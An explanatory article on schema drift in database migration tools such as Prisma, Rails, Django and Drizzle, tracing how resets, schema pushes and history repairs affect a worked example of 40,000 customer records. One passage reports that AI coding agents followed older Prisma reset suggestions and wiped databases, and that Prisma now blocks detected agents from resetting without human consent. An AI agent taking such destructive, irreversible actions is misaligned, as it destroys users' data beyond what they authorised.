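# Database migration tools that offer a reset when the schema has drifted

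## What is schema drift, and why would a tool answer it with a reset?

Most web applications keep their data in tables in a relational database. A `customer` table has a row for each customer and a column for each fact that the business records about them. The *schema* is the structure of the database: its tables, their columns, the type of value each column accepts, and constraints such as "no two customers share an id". The schema doesn't include the rows, so an empty `customer` table can have the same schema as one with 40,000 rows. A program that checks only the schema will find nothing wrong with the empty table.

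When a change to an application requires a change to its database schema, such as a new column, a developer writes a *migration*, a file of steps that takes the schema from one version to the next. *Active Record Migrations*, a guide for the Ruby web framework Ruby on Rails, describes a schema that starts empty and gets a new version with each migration. *Migrations*, the equivalent guide for the Python framework Django, compares migration files to the saved steps in a project's version control. The developer makes the file once, and the same file then runs on colleagues' machines, on a staging server and eventually on the live system.

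Projects need this because they rarely have just one database. Real Python's *Django Migrations* describes the usual arrangement as one database for each developer, one for testing and one with live data. A *development database* often sits on the developer's own laptop and contains seed data, meaning sample rows that a script loads. The *production database* holds the records of real users. A tool connects to whichever database is specified in the *connection string*, which contains the address and credentials and is often stored in a file named `.env`. The developer can therefore type the same command for either database.

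The same files run against many copies of the database, so each copy needs a *history table* that records which migrations it has already had. Each time a migration succeeds, Rails adds a row with its version number to a table called `schema_migrations`. Prisma, a database library for TypeScript, uses a table called `_prisma_migrations`. This table also stores a checksum, a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents, which lets Prisma check whether anyone has changed or deleted a file since it was applied. The ordered files and the history table together make up the *migration history*.

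### A column that no migration mentions

Take a shop whose code contains two migrations:

```sql
-- 001
CREATE TABLE customer (id integer PRIMARY KEY, name text);
-- 002
ALTER TABLE customer ADD COLUMN email text;
```

Both migrations have run in production and are listed in the history table, and `customer` has grown to 40,000 rows. Then someone uses a console on the production database to add a `phone` column by hand. Over the next weeks the shop fills it with phone numbers. The manual change doesn't alter any file in the code or add a row to the history table.

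Anyone who now replays the history, running 001 and then 002 on an empty database, gets a different table from the live one:

| | Columns of `customer` | Rows |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of 001 and 002 | id, name, email | 0 |
| Live database | id, name, email, phone | 40,000 |

The two schemas differ by one column, `phone`, and that difference is *schema drift*. The difference in rows doesn't count as drift, for the reason given above. Prisma defines drift as a database schema that is out of sync with the migration history.

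The history table doesn't show the drift, because it lists 001 and 002, and both did run. Redgate's *Detecting Database Drift during Flyway Database Development* says the same of Flyway, Redgate's own migration tool, whose table records each migration and when it ran but can't reveal drift. To find the `phone` column, a tool has to compare the live schema with the result of replaying the migrations. Prisma's development command does this using a scratch database. Django works out changes by comparing the code with the migration files, without checking the database, so Django warns that hand edits to a database only show up as errors when a later migration touches the affected table. In the shop's case, the error might come months later, when a developer writes a migration 003 that adds `phone`. The migration would run on every laptop but fail in production, where the column already exists.

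### Three kinds of disagreement

The `phone` column is an example of someone changing the live schema outside the migrations. People can do this through a console or with *schema push*, a command that compares the live database with the schema in the code and changes the database to match, without writing a migration file. Prisma lists its own push command, `prisma db push`, among the causes of drift.

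A mismatch can also start in the migration files. Suppose a developer edits 002 after it has run, giving `email` a maximum length. The live column won't get that limit, because the history table already lists 002 as applied. According to the Ruby on Rails documentation, running the migrate command again after such an edit does nothing; users have to roll the migration back first or write a new one. Prisma and Flyway both detect that the file's text has changed, but the edit may not change the schema. Larson (2022), in *Make Prisma Ignore a Migration Change*, describes adding only a comment to an applied migration and getting a prompt to reset the whole database.

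An applied migration file may also be missing, typically after a developer switches code branches (parallel versions of the same project). Suppose she writes migration 003, which adds a `birthday` column, and runs it on her development database. She then switches to a colleague's branch that doesn't include 003. The file is no longer on her disk, but her database still has the column and its history table still lists 003. Rails marks these entries "NO FILE" in its status listing.

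Prisma uses "schema drift" only for changes made outside the migrations and calls an edited or missing migration file a "migration history conflict". The two have different remedies. The original version of an edited or missing file usually still exists in version control, and Prisma recommends restoring the file or reverting the edit rather than resetting. A column added by hand through a console has no earlier file to restore. Prisma's development command offers a reset in all of these cases, so a developer who reads only the prompt will not learn that an edited or missing file can usually be fixed without a reset.

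### The comparison does not show which side is right

For the shop, a tool can report only that the live table has a `phone` column and the history doesn't. There are at least two possible explanations. A developer may have tried out the column and forgotten about it, in which case the column should go. Or an engineer may have added it on purpose during an emergency and the business now depends on it, in which case the migration files need correcting. Prisma gives a realistic example of a deliberate change, in which someone causes drift by adding an index (a lookup structure that speeds up searches) directly to a production database because a query has become slow. An index left over from an experiment would produce an identical report.

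The facts that would show which of the two explanations is right are in someone's memory, a chat thread or a ticket. The rows provide some evidence, since a column with 40,000 phone numbers looks more like part of a working feature than an empty column does. But a schema comparison doesn't read rows, and a full column could still be left over from a botched import.

Sometimes the developer who receives a drift report can't explain the drift. A user whose question appears on Answer Overflow, a site that collects programming questions, had upgraded Prisma from version 6.0.1 to 6.5.0 without changing any migration or schema file. Prisma then reported drift. The only difference was an added extension, `pg_cron`, which runs scheduled jobs inside a PostgreSQL database. The message included the reset command and a warning that all data would be lost.

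A renamed column raises the same difficulty on a smaller scale. If someone renames `name` to `full_name` by hand, the comparison shows one column missing and one extra, just as it would if someone had deleted `name` and added an unrelated `full_name`. Prisma's *Understanding Migrations* says that schema push can't recognise a rename.

Tools get around this by convention, declaring one side to be the "source of truth", but they differ on which side. Prisma treats the migrations folder as the source of truth for the history of the data model. In Ruby on Rails, migrations are not the authoritative source, and "Your database remains the source of truth". By default, Rails writes a file, `schema.rb`, by inspecting the database after each migration, so a column that someone added by hand to a developer's copy could end up in the code. Either convention is defensible as a default, but neither is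 evidence about the `phone` column.

### What each answer does to 40,000 customers

Let *H* be the migration history, *R(H)* the schema that results from replaying it on an empty database, and *L* the live schema. Drift means that *L* ≠ *R(H)*. A developer can resolve the drift by changing either *L* or *H*.

| Answer | What changes | Columns afterwards | Effect on the 40,000 rows |
|---|---|---|---|
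| Reset | *L*, rebuilt from nothing | id, name, email | Deletes all of them |
| Schema push | *L*, altered in place | id, name, email | Keeps the rows, deletes every phone number |
| Repair of the history | *H* | id, name, email, phone | Deletes nothing |

A *reset* drops the database, or all the tables in it, and rebuilds the structure from the code. The shop's `customer` table comes back with three columns and no rows. Every other table is also rebuilt empty, including the ones that had no drift. If the project has a seed script, Prisma runs it after the reset. The table may then contain a few invented customers, which can make the system look at a glance as if it is working.

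Schema push works out the statements needed to make the live table match the schema in the code, which lists id, name and email. Here it needs only one statement, which drops the column `phone`. According to the manual for PostgreSQL, a widely used database system, "Whatever data was in the column disappears." The names and email addresses remain. Prisma's version of the command stops when it detects that data could be lost, and continues only if the user accepts the loss, at the prompt or in advance with a force flag.

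Repairing the history instead makes the migrations match the live table. A developer writes a migration 003 that adds `phone` and marks it as already applied in production's history table, so that it never runs there. Replaying 001, 002 and 003 now gives the same four columns as the live table. This leaves production's `customer` table unchanged, and every other copy of the database gets the column by running 003 as usual. But somebody first has to decide that the column should stay.

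Prisma does leave that decision to a person. According to its troubleshooting guide for development databases, developers should reset the database if they don't want the manual change. If they want to keep it, they should copy it into the code and generate a new migration. Even then, the development command asks for a reset before it applies the new migration, which would restore the `phone` column but not the phone numbers stored in it.

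### Why reset is the easy answer to build

Reset is by far the easiest response to program. The tool drops everything, then runs the migration files in order. It needs both abilities anyway, because creating a database for a new colleague also means running all the files on an empty one. Because the tool doesn't have to examine *L*, the same few lines of code handle a stray column, an edited file, a missing file and any combination of them.

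Push is harder because the tool must compute a difference and turn it into statements that may fail on the existing rows. The standard failure is adding a required column with no default value to a table that already has rows, since the database has nothing to put in the new column for those rows. In that situation, Prisma prompts the user to reset. Repair is harder still, because one of its steps requires judging what people intended.

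Correctness is another reason to reset, because migration files may contain any SQL, the language of relational databases, including views and triggers that Prisma's schema format may be unable to describe. According to a guide to Prisma's migration engine hosted by Mintlify, a documentation platform, resetting and reapplying every file is the only way to guarantee a match, and a push would lose the custom parts. The guide isn't on Prisma's own site, so it deserves some caution, but Ruby on Rails has a similar limitation. Its `schema.rb` can't express triggers or stored procedures, according to the project's developers. Larson gives a similar explanation from the user's side. He says Prisma can't determine what an edit changed and apply only that part, so it reapplies everything, and he thinks this is almost always what a developer wants.

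On a development database, a reset is probably the right answer. The rows are sample data, the seed script restores them, and a reset takes perhaps a minute. Prisma's *Troubleshooting* calls fixing the cause and then resetting the "easiest way" to deal with a migration that has failed in development. Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, writes on Prisma's own blog that the company meant reset as a development tool for starting from scratch, but that older versions suggested it whenever the database got into a state they couldn't manage. People followed the suggestion, and later their coding agents (AI systems that edit code and run commands) did too. Prisma 8, which Prisma still describes as a release candidate, has no reset command, so this behaviour applies to versions up to 7.

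If all the files run, a reset guarantees that *L* = *R(H)*, whatever *L* was before. This means only that one database agrees with the files on one machine, and the files may themselves be wrong. In an example from Prisma, a developer edits an applied migration so that a text column allows 560 characters instead of 550, and then resets. The replay produces 560, but the schema in the code still has 550, so Prisma generates another migration to change it back. The development database is now consistent, but every later deployment to production prints a warning that someone has modified an applied migration, because production ran the original. According to Ruby on Rails, old migrations may also no longer run correctly if they rely on application code that has since changed. A replay can then stop partway, after the tool has already dropped the old tables.

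## How does Prisma detect drift, and what does its reset delete?

Prisma users usually encounter schema drift when they run `prisma migrate dev`, which turns a change in the code into a new migration. Suppose someone at the shop adds a `birthday` field to the customer model and runs the command, expecting a file with one `ALTER TABLE` statement. In versions up to 7, Prisma first checks whether the database still matches the existing migrations.

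Developers shouldn't run this command on the production database. Deployments use `prisma migrate deploy`, which applies the migrations that a database hasn't had yet. According to Prisma's *Development and production*, `migrate deploy` doesn't detect drift or reset anything. The shop could therefore keep deploying without finding out about its `phone` column, as long as no new migration touched it. Prisma would report the column only if someone ran `migrate dev` on the production database or a copy of it. In the example that follows, someone accidentally runs it on production because the `.env` file on their laptop contains the production connection string.

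### How `migrate dev` finds the `phone` column

To detect drift, Prisma replays the migration files on a *shadow database*, a second database that exists only for this purpose. Prisma describes the check in five steps:

1. Prisma creates an empty shadow database with a name that starts with `prisma_migrate_shadow_db_`. It uses the login from the project's connection string, so the shadow database sits on the same server as the real one.
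2. It runs the migration history in the shadow database. For the shop, this means 001 and then 002.
3. It reads the structure of the shadow database, a step called introspection. The `customer` table there has the columns id, name and email.
4. It compares this structure with the database in the connection string, where `customer` has id, name, email and phone.
5. It reports drift if the two differ, as they do here.

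The report lists each difference with a plus sign for something added or a minus sign for something removed. The signs describe the change from the expected schema to the actual one, so the shop would see a plus sign next to `phone`. The plus sign means that the live database already has the column, though it's easy to misread as an offer to add it. The reports that users have posted online contain no row counts.

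Prisma's drift report probably misses some differences. Prisma can compare only the features it supports, and according to Prisma's *diff*, the reference page for a related command, differences in views and triggers (small routines that the database runs whenever a row changes) don't show up. Drift detection translates the shadow database into Prisma's own schema format, so it likely misses them too. If an engineer at the shop had also added a trigger by hand, the report would probably leave it out, but a reset would still delete it along with its table.

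The replay also takes time. A single run of `migrate dev` could replay the migrations up to three times, usually with identical results, according to Prisma's description of a code change, *feat(perf): ORM-623 add cache for migration data*. This was especially slow on remote databases, so Prisma now stores the first result and reuses it where it can.

### Edited and missing files

Prisma checks for edited and missing migration files separately, without the shadow database. For this it uses the checksums in the `_prisma_migrations` table. The two tests overlap only partly. Taken on its own, each would give these results for the shop:

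| What happened | Comparison with the shadow database | Checksum test |
|---|---|---|
| Someone added `phone` to the live table by hand | Extra column | Nothing |
| Someone added a comment to 002 after it had run | Nothing | Edited file |
| Someone gave `email` a length limit in 002 after it had run | Different column type | Edited file |
| 003 added `birthday`, then a branch switch removed the file | Extra column | Missing file |

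Prisma's troubleshooting guide for version 6 leads to a reset in all four cases, even the one with the comment. By contrast, `migrate deploy` only warns about an edited file and continues, and it gives no warning about a missing file.

If neither test finds a problem, Prisma compares the end state of the migration history with the schema in the code and writes a new migration with the SQL needed to change the first into the second. It warns about any data loss this SQL would cause, applies the migration to the database and drops the shadow database.

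### What `migrate reset` deletes

According to *reset*, Prisma's reference page for version 7, a reset drops the database, creates a new one with the same name, applies all the migrations and runs the seed scripts.

What the first step drops depends on the database system. In MySQL, Prisma drops the whole database, and in SQLite, it drops the file that contains the database. In PostgreSQL and Microsoft SQL Server, it drops a "schema", which in those systems means a namespace, or named group of tables inside a database. PostgreSQL's default namespace is `public`, which is why many of Prisma's messages mention resetting the "public" schema. If the shop uses PostgreSQL, the reset deletes `customer`, every other table in `public` and the history table. Tables in another namespace would survive, unless Prisma manages that one too.

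If the server doesn't let the user drop a database or a namespace, Prisma performs a *soft reset*, which keeps the database or namespace but deletes what is in it. Despite its name, a soft reset deletes all the rows. skills.sh's *prisma-cli-migrate-reset* (2026), a page of instructions for coding agents, describes it as deleting all data and tables. An early bug report, copied in Lightrun's *Error while creating a new migration with a shadow database*, shows that Prisma deletes the objects one after another. In that case, Prisma tried to delete some custom types before the tables that used them, and the soft reset failed.

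The new database has the same name as the old one, so the shop's application can still connect to it. Staff may see a site that seems to have no customers instead of a connection error.

Prisma's own material is inconsistent about the fourth step, running the seed script. According to both the reference page and Prisma's page on known limitations in version 7, a reset triggers the script. But the Prisma 7 instructions for coding agents on SkillsMP, a directory of such files, tell users to run the seed command themselves after `migrate reset`. The inconsistency may come from a change to a different command, `migrate dev`, which stopped running seed scripts in version 7, according to Prisma's *dev* page.

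None of the four steps makes a backup, so the 40,000 customer records and the `phone` column can be recovered only from backups made separately. No migration mentions the column, so after the reset the drift report on the developer's screen may be the most convenient record of it.

Prisma prompts for confirmation before a reset unless the user adds the `--force` flag. Since version 6.15, it also blocks coding agents it detects from running the command until a person consents.

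### What schema push deletes

`prisma db push` ignores the migration files, so it doesn't replay them or need a shadow database. According to Prisma, users can't preview the changes it will make.

At the shop, where a push would drop `phone`, the user can accept the loss with `--accept-data-loss`. The other option, `--force-reset`, is far more destructive because it resets the database before the push, according to skills.sh's *prisma-cli-db-push*. That would delete every customer record and the contents of every other table that the reset covers.

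Madden compares the older force flags to blank cheques, because a user who types `--accept-data-loss` accepts whatever the command destroys. Suppose a developer at the shop reads a warning about `phone` and decides that the column can be dropped. Before she reruns the command with the flag, a colleague adds a `notes` column by hand and starts filling it in. The second run will drop both columns, although she was only warned about `phone`.

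Using `db push` can also lead to a later reset. The change isn't recorded in the `_prisma_migrations` table, so the next run of `migrate dev` detects drift. Prisma's documentation presents this as a normal way to work. In its example, a developer tries several versions of a `tags` field with `db push`, then runs `migrate dev` to record the final one. Prisma reports drift, prompts for a reset, and generates the migration after the database is reset.

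That workflow is fine for a prototype with a few sample rows, but Prisma doesn't limit `db push` to prototyping. It recommends `db push` over migrations for PlanetScale, a hosted database service, and for the MongoDB database system, `db push` replaces `migrate dev`. So finding `db push` in a project's scripts is weak evidence that the project's data is disposable.

### Why Prisma wipes the shadow database without asking

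A replay gives the right result only if it starts from an empty database. If a `customer` table were left over from an earlier run, migration 001 would fail, because PostgreSQL can't create a table that already exists. When Prisma creates the shadow database itself, the database holds no data to lose, so asking for confirmation would only interrupt the user.

Many users can't let Prisma create the shadow database, though. On PostgreSQL, the login in the connection string must be a superuser or have permission to create databases. Users ran into this early on, according to another bug report copied in Lightrun's *Prisma Migrate*. Hosted databases are often stricter. Some providers let customers create or drop databases only through a web page, and some allow only one database. Azure SQL, Microsoft's hosted service, disables the automatic creation of shadow databases.

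In these cases, Prisma tells users to create a dedicated shadow database by hand and enter its address in the project's configuration. In version 7, the two addresses sit next to each other:

```ts
datasource: {
  url: env("DATABASE_URL"),
  shadowDatabaseUrl: env("SHADOW_DATABASE_URL"),
}
```

Prisma no longer drops the shadow database at the end of the run. Instead, it soft-resets whatever database is at the second address at the start of each run and, as Madden points out, does so without a prompt. The reason for not prompting was that Prisma had just created the database itself, which is no longer true.

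Prisma's documentation warns users not to enter the same value for both settings, because that "might delete all the data in your database". Suppose both addresses lead to the shop's production database and the run goes ahead. Prisma first empties the database and then replays migrations 001 and 002 in it. If it follows the documented order, it next compares the database with itself. It would find no drift, because emptying the database removed the `phone` column, and would go on to create the `birthday` migration.

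This can go wrong even when the two addresses differ. A developer could have a local database at `url` and paste the production address into `shadowDatabaseUrl`. Prisma will then wipe production and apply the new migration to the local database. Anyone who checks which database the project uses will probably look at `url` and see nothing wrong. Madden links this kind of mistake to a wiped production database in July 2026.

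Prisma's developers have since worked on a safeguard. CodSpeed's *prisma-engines*, a page that tracks the performance of Prisma's engine, lists a development branch in which Prisma will not use a shadow database that already contains tables unless the user consents. This applies even if the only table is `_prisma_migrations`. The developers reason that such a database is either a real one or left over from a crashed run.

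### A comparison that can wipe a database

The same danger applies to `prisma migrate diff`, which sounds like a command that only reads. It compares two schemas, such as the schema file in the code and a live database, and prints the changes needed to turn one into the other. Prisma launched it in version 3.9.0 for troubleshooting, so people are likely to use it when something has already gone wrong.

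Prisma can compare the schema file with a live database without replaying migrations. If one of the two sources is a folder of migrations, Prisma has to run the files in a shadow database to find out what schema they produce, as it does in `migrate dev`.

The shop would need this form of the command to compare the migrations folder with the production database and find out how production differs from 001 and 002. Prisma's documentation gives almost the same example for an emergency change made directly in production. The command prints the SQL that adds `phone` and changes nothing in the database at `url`, but it wipes the database at `shadowDatabaseUrl` if the project has one configured.

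Before version 7, users could pass the shadow database's address as a command-line option. Prisma 7 removed that option and takes the address from the configuration file, so someone who reads the command before approving it will not see the address of the database that Prisma is about to empty.

### From a yes-or-no question to an error message

Until early 2025, when `migrate dev` detected drift, it reported that it needed to reset the database, warned that all data would be lost and prompted the user to confirm. The default answer was "no", so a user who pressed Enter kept their data. But Prisma generates a migration only if it has found no drift, so a user who answered "no" didn't get the migration they had asked for.

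Some users did not expect a reset prompt when they ran `migrate dev` with `--create-only`, an option that writes the migration file without applying it so that a developer can edit it first. Lightrun's *`npx prisma migrate dev --create-only` actually resets database* reproduces a complaint from one user who ran it on a PostgreSQL database hosted by Amazon, where Prisma found two tables that no migration had created. The user had answered "yes" and acknowledged that Prisma had announced the reset, but was still surprised that a command for creating a file would modify the database. In July 2021, a Prisma maintainer filed the issue under "works as intended, but counter-intuitive".

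The user had a point, because Prisma can write the file without changing the live database. It works out a new migration by comparing the migration history with the schema in the code, without using the rows in the live database. A March 2022 comment in the same thread supports this. The commenter let Prisma reset a development database to get the migration file, and `migrate deploy` then applied that file to production without a reset.

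Some caution is justified, because a migration planned from the history alone can fail on a database that has drifted, as one that adds `phone` would at the shop. But that risk is a reason to warn the developer before applying the migration file, and it doesn't justify deleting 40,000 rows before Prisma writes the file.

A second complaint, in Lightrun's *`migrate dev --create-only` with empty schema but existing database schema detects drift*, came from a user with one table in the database and no models yet in the Prisma schema. With no migrations, the expected schema is empty, so every existing table counts as drift. If a team tries Prisma on a database it has used for years, the first run of `migrate dev` will report the entire database as drift unless the team first follows Prisma's separate procedure for existing databases.

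Prisma removed the reset prompt in version 6.5.0, released in March 2025. In the release notes, Prisma acknowledged that "no" had been the default but called "having this prompt in the first place" a mistake. Since then, `migrate dev` stops with an error when it finds drift or can't apply a migration cleanly. Users who want a reset have to run `prisma migrate reset` themselves.

Users can therefore no longer lose a database by pressing one key in the middle of a different task. But according to Prisma's changelog for the release, the error will suggest a workaround such as `migrate reset`, and the result looks much like the old prompt. In *Upgrade from 6.0.1 -> 6.5.0 broke migrate dev*, the question about the `pg_cron` extension, Vincent posted the output of both versions. Both contain the same list of differences, followed by a message that Prisma needs to reset the "public" schema. The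 old output continues with the yes-or-no question, and the new one with a message that the user may run `prisma migrate reset` to drop the development database. The new output doesn't mention any way to keep the data.

A script can run `migrate reset` unattended, because a force flag skips its confirmation. This wasn't possible with the old reset prompt in `migrate dev`. According to Prisma's page on known limitations, that command doesn't support non-interactive runs, in which no person is at a terminal to answer. Several documentation pages for version 7 still describe the old behavior, in which `migrate dev` prompts users to reset.

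The suggested command didn't help Vincent. He ran `migrate reset`, which worked, but `migrate dev` then reported the same drift. The reset had rebuilt the `public` namespace but left `pg_cron` installed. He couldn't add the extension to a migration, because PostgreSQL allows `pg_cron` in only one database per server, so the replay in the shadow database would fail. In version 6.4.1 and earlier, he had got past the problem by typing "y" each time to let Prisma reset his local database. When he last wrote, he was looking into running a second Supabase database (a hosted form of PostgreSQL) as a shadow database that he would configure by hand.

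## What do Rails, Django, Drizzle and similar tools do when history and database disagree?

Prisma could report drift to Vincent only because it replays the migration files and compares the result with the live database. Most other migration tools don't make that comparison. Rails, Django and Laravel, a framework for PHP, check which migration files have already run on a database, so none of them would find the shop's `phone` column. Drizzle and TypeORM, two database libraries for TypeScript, can read the live schema, but they compare it with the schema in the code and then alter the database to match the code.

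Each of these tools has a command or setting that would delete some or all of the shop's data, but most don't prompt the user to use it.

### Rails records only version numbers

According to the Rails 8.1 guide, `db:migrate` runs any migration file whose version number isn't in `schema_migrations`. Rails doesn't store checksums, so an edit to 002 produces no message. The `phone` column doesn't produce one either. A missing file shows up only if someone requests the status listing.

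Rails reports only one kind of mismatch, a migration file that hasn't run yet. In Code Climate's copy of *activerecord/lib/active_record/railties/databases.rake*, the Rails source file that defines the database commands, Rails checks for pending migrations before it loads seed data. If it finds any, it lists them and gives the command to run them, `bin/rails db:migrate`. The message doesn't mention a reset.

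Other mismatches appear as database errors. Suppose the shop's migration 003 adds a `birthday` column and then a `phone` column. In production, adding `phone` fails because the column already exists. On PostgreSQL, Rails runs each migration in a transaction, so the database also undoes the `birthday` change. MySQL can't undo schema changes this way, so the `birthday` column stays. The history table has no row for 003, so the next attempt fails at `birthday`. According to the Rails guide, users should roll back such leftovers manually. If the database holds only sample rows, a reset is probably quicker.

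Rails has two reset commands. `db:reset` drops and recreates the database, loads the schema file (`schema.rb` by default) and runs the seed script. `db:migrate:reset` drops and recreates the database, then runs every migration, but doesn't run the seed script.

In Rails, `db:reset` and `db:migrate:reset` can produce different schemas. Suppose a developer adds a `notes` column to her own database by hand and then runs an unrelated migration. Afterwards Rails inspects her database and writes `notes` into `schema.rb`. From then on, `db:reset` recreates the column, without its data, but `db:migrate:reset` leaves it out. The shop's `phone` column exists only in production, where new Rails applications don't update `schema.rb`, so both commands would rebuild `customer` with only id, name and email. Either command would delete the 40,000 real customers, though `db:reset` would add the sample ones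 from the seed script.

Replaying the migrations can itself cause drift. The Rails guide warns that this may happen with `db:migrate:reset` if someone has altered, reordered or removed migrations. The problem could then spread because, according to the source code, the command's last step, `db:migrate`, normally rewrites `schema.rb` from the new database. If someone had edited a migration long after it ran in production, the edited version's changes would end up in the file that colleagues use to build their databases.

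Both resets start with `db:drop`. By default, this drops the development and test databases, but if the environment variable `DATABASE_URL` is set, Rails drops the database at that address instead. Rails checks for production databases before dropping anything.

Nothing in the name of another command, `db:schema:load`, suggests that it deletes data. Rails describes it as loading the schema file into the database. That file looks like one long migration, with an entry like this for each table:

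```ruby
create_table "customer", force: :cascade do |t|
  t.text "name"
  t.text "email"
end
```

The `force` option makes Rails drop any existing table with the same name before it creates the new one. With the value `:cascade`, Rails also drops objects that depend on the table, such as foreign keys in other tables that refer to it. Loading the file into a database that already had a `customer` table would fail without `force`, but with it Rails deletes the shop's 40,000 customer records and creates an empty table.

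Cal Blueprint's *Migrations and Database Management*, notes from a student software group, describes `db:schema:load` as deleting all data in the current database. That is close, but tables not listed in `schema.rb` would survive. Projects can instead store their schema as SQL in `structure.sql`. On PostgreSQL, that file normally contains plain `CREATE TABLE` statements, so loading it over existing tables should cause an error instead of deleting the data.

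The same step is part of `db:setup`, which creates the database, loads the schema and adds the seed data. Running it on an existing database drops the tables, although it sounds like a command for new databases only. Rails reports that the database exists, then loads the schema file anyway. `db:prepare` is safer because it loads the schema only if the tables don't exist yet. The Rails guide describes it as safe to run repeatedly.

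The guide also recommends `db:seed:replant` for reloading seed data. According to the source code, this command first truncates the tables, which deletes all their rows but keeps their structure. On the shop's production database, it would replace the customer records with sample data and leave the `phone` column in place.

### Django checks the order of migrations, not the tables

A Django project consists of apps, each with its own migrations, and a migration can depend on one from another app. Suppose the shop has an `orders` app whose first migration depends on the first migration of its `customers` app. If the history table lists `orders.0001` but not `customers.0001`, Django stops with an `InconsistentMigrationHistory` error and reports that `orders.0001` was applied before its dependency, `customers.0001`.

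Teams often run into this when they replace Django's built-in user model after running the first migrations. Django's admin app depends on the project's user model, so after the switch, the history table lists the admin migration as applied even though the migration it now depends on has never run.

Both `migrate`, which applies migrations, and `makemigrations`, which writes them, run this check, so a failure keeps the team from changing the schema in the usual way until someone fixes the history. The error message doesn't suggest how to fix it. The error also reveals little about the state of the tables, because Django compares only the names in the history table with the dependencies in the files. The history table has no checksums, so an edited file passes. The check also skips any applied migration whose file is missing.

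Django's built-in `flush` command wouldn't fix an inconsistent history or drift. It deletes the rows from the project's tables but keeps the tables. According to Django, it doesn't clear the record of which migrations have run, so the inconsistent-history error would come back the next time anyone ran `migrate`. At the shop, `flush` would delete all 40,000 customers and leave an empty table that still had the extra column.

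Django's `flush` doesn't restore a database to its original condition. Code Climate's *django/core/management/commands/flush.py* includes the command's help text, which warns that `flush` also removes data added during migrations and "Does not achieve a 'fresh install' state." Suppose one of a shop's migrations filled a `country` table with the countries it delivers to. After a `flush`, the table is empty, but the history table still lists that migration as applied, so running `migrate` again won't restore the countries. Debian's *flush.py*, from Django 5.2.5, has the same opening warning about deleting all data.

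Django's advice for starting over with no tables and a clean history is to drop the database and run `migrate`. Django has no built-in command for dropping a database, so developers use the database's own tools or `reset_db`, a command from the add-on package django-extensions. `reset_db` drops the whole database, including the `phone` column, the history table and every row, and creates an empty one with the same name. It doesn't rebuild the tables, so the shop's site would stop working until someone ran `migrate`.

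Django can also run migrations backwards. `python manage.py migrate customers zero` undoes every migration in the `customers` app, starting with the latest. Undoing a migration that created a table drops the table, so this deletes the shop's customer records, as `reset_db` does. It doesn't touch the tables of apps that don't depend on `customers`. If one of the migrations can't be reversed, Django stops with an error.

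This is hard to guess from the word "zero". When Django was at version 2.2, someone complained in its issue tracker that the help text just tells users to enter the name "zero" to "unapply all migrations". They pointed out that the migrations guide didn't explain what unapplying meant or how to take an app back to its starting point.

Running migrations backwards can also create new drift. Suppose the developer from earlier, who ran 003 and then switched to a branch without that file, now runs `migrate customers zero` followed by `migrate`. Django drops the table and rebuilds it from 001 and 002, but because the file for 003 is missing, the history table still lists that migration as applied. When she switches back to her own branch, Django won't run 003 again, so her table will have no `birthday` column. Dropping the whole database would have avoided this by removing the history table too.

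### Drizzle compares the live database with the code

With Drizzle's command-line tool, Drizzle Kit, a developer can generate migration files and apply them with `drizzle-kit migrate`, or skip the files and push the schema with `drizzle-kit push`. According to Drizzle, `push` reads the schema in the code and the schema of the live database, works out the SQL that would make the database match the code, and runs it.

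Since it reads the live database, `push` does notice the `phone` column. But it never looks at the migration history, so it has no concept of drift. If the code lists only id, name and email, then `phone` is simply a column to remove:

```sql
ALTER TABLE customer DROP COLUMN phone;
```

Drizzle Kit asks for confirmation before running statements that would lose data. In Supermodel Tools' *pgPush()*, a copy of the PostgreSQL code from Drizzle Kit's older 0.x versions, the prompt lists those statements, followed by "THIS ACTION WILL CAUSE DATA LOSS AND CANNOT BE REVERTED", and then gives a set of options, the first of which is "No, abort".

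The 0.x versions also count the rows in the affected table, which Prisma's drift report doesn't appear to do. At the shop, the warning would show that the table has 40,000 rows, which should make most people hesitate if they thought they were connected to a development database. The count is less useful for deciding whether the column matters, because it would be the same even if nobody had ever filled in the `phone` column.

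The code also contains a list of tables to truncate. Drizzle Kit 0.x adds a table to this list when the new schema gives it a required column with no default value and the table already has rows. PostgreSQL can't add such a column until the rows are gone. So a developer who adds a required `birthday` column to the `customer` table in the shop's code could delete every customer with one confirmation.

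Users can skip this confirmation with `--force`, which Drizzle added in version 0.23.0. NewReleases' *npm drizzle-kit 0.23.0* describes it as accepting all data-loss statements automatically. The option works only on the command line, so a project can't turn it on in its configuration file, but it can put the full command in a script.

Version 1.0, which NewReleases' *npm drizzle-kit 1.0.0-rc.3* lists as a release candidate, keeps `--force` and adds `--explain`, which prints the planned SQL without running it. It also changes which tables are at risk. Drizzle's *Changes in v1* explains that `push` used to manage only the `public` namespace unless the project's configuration listed others, but now manages all namespaces by default. If the shop's analysts keep their own tables in an `analytics` namespace, and the code doesn't mention those tables, a `push` after the upgrade would presumably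 treat them as surplus. The `schemaFilter` setting restores the narrower scope.

### When a rename looks like a deletion

Before it can work out the SQL, Drizzle Kit sometimes has to settle whether a column is new or has a new name. Suppose a developer at the shop changes `name` to `full_name` in the code. As with a rename by hand, the comparison shows only one column missing and one extra, and two sets of statements would make the schemas match:

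```sql
-- read as a rename
ALTER TABLE customer RENAME COLUMN name TO full_name;

-- read as a deletion and an addition
ALTER TABLE customer ADD COLUMN full_name text;
ALTER TABLE customer DROP COLUMN name;
```

Both produce a table with the columns id, full_name and email (plus `phone`, if it survives). The values are very different:

| id | `name` before | `full_name` after a rename | `full_name` after a deletion and an addition |
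|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana Ruiz | Ana Ruiz | no value |
| 2 | Tom Okafor | Tom Okafor | no value |
| 3 | Li Wei | Li Wei | no value |

The shop would still have 40,000 customer records, with ids and email addresses but no names. Any later schema comparison would show nothing wrong.

According to Drizzle, Drizzle Kit can't automatically distinguish a rename from a deletion and an addition, so it prompts the user to choose. The prompt appears whenever a comparison finds both a new and a missing item of the same kind, even if the two are unrelated.

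When the shop's developer adds `birthday` to the code and runs `push`, the table has a `phone` column that isn't in the code and lacks the new `birthday` column. Drizzle Kit therefore prompts her to say whether `birthday` is a new column or a new name for `phone`. If she answers that it's new, Drizzle Kit generates SQL to drop `phone`. If she answers that it's a rename, the phone numbers end up in a column called `birthday`, or the command fails because they aren't dates. To get both columns, she has to cancel and add `phone` to the code first.

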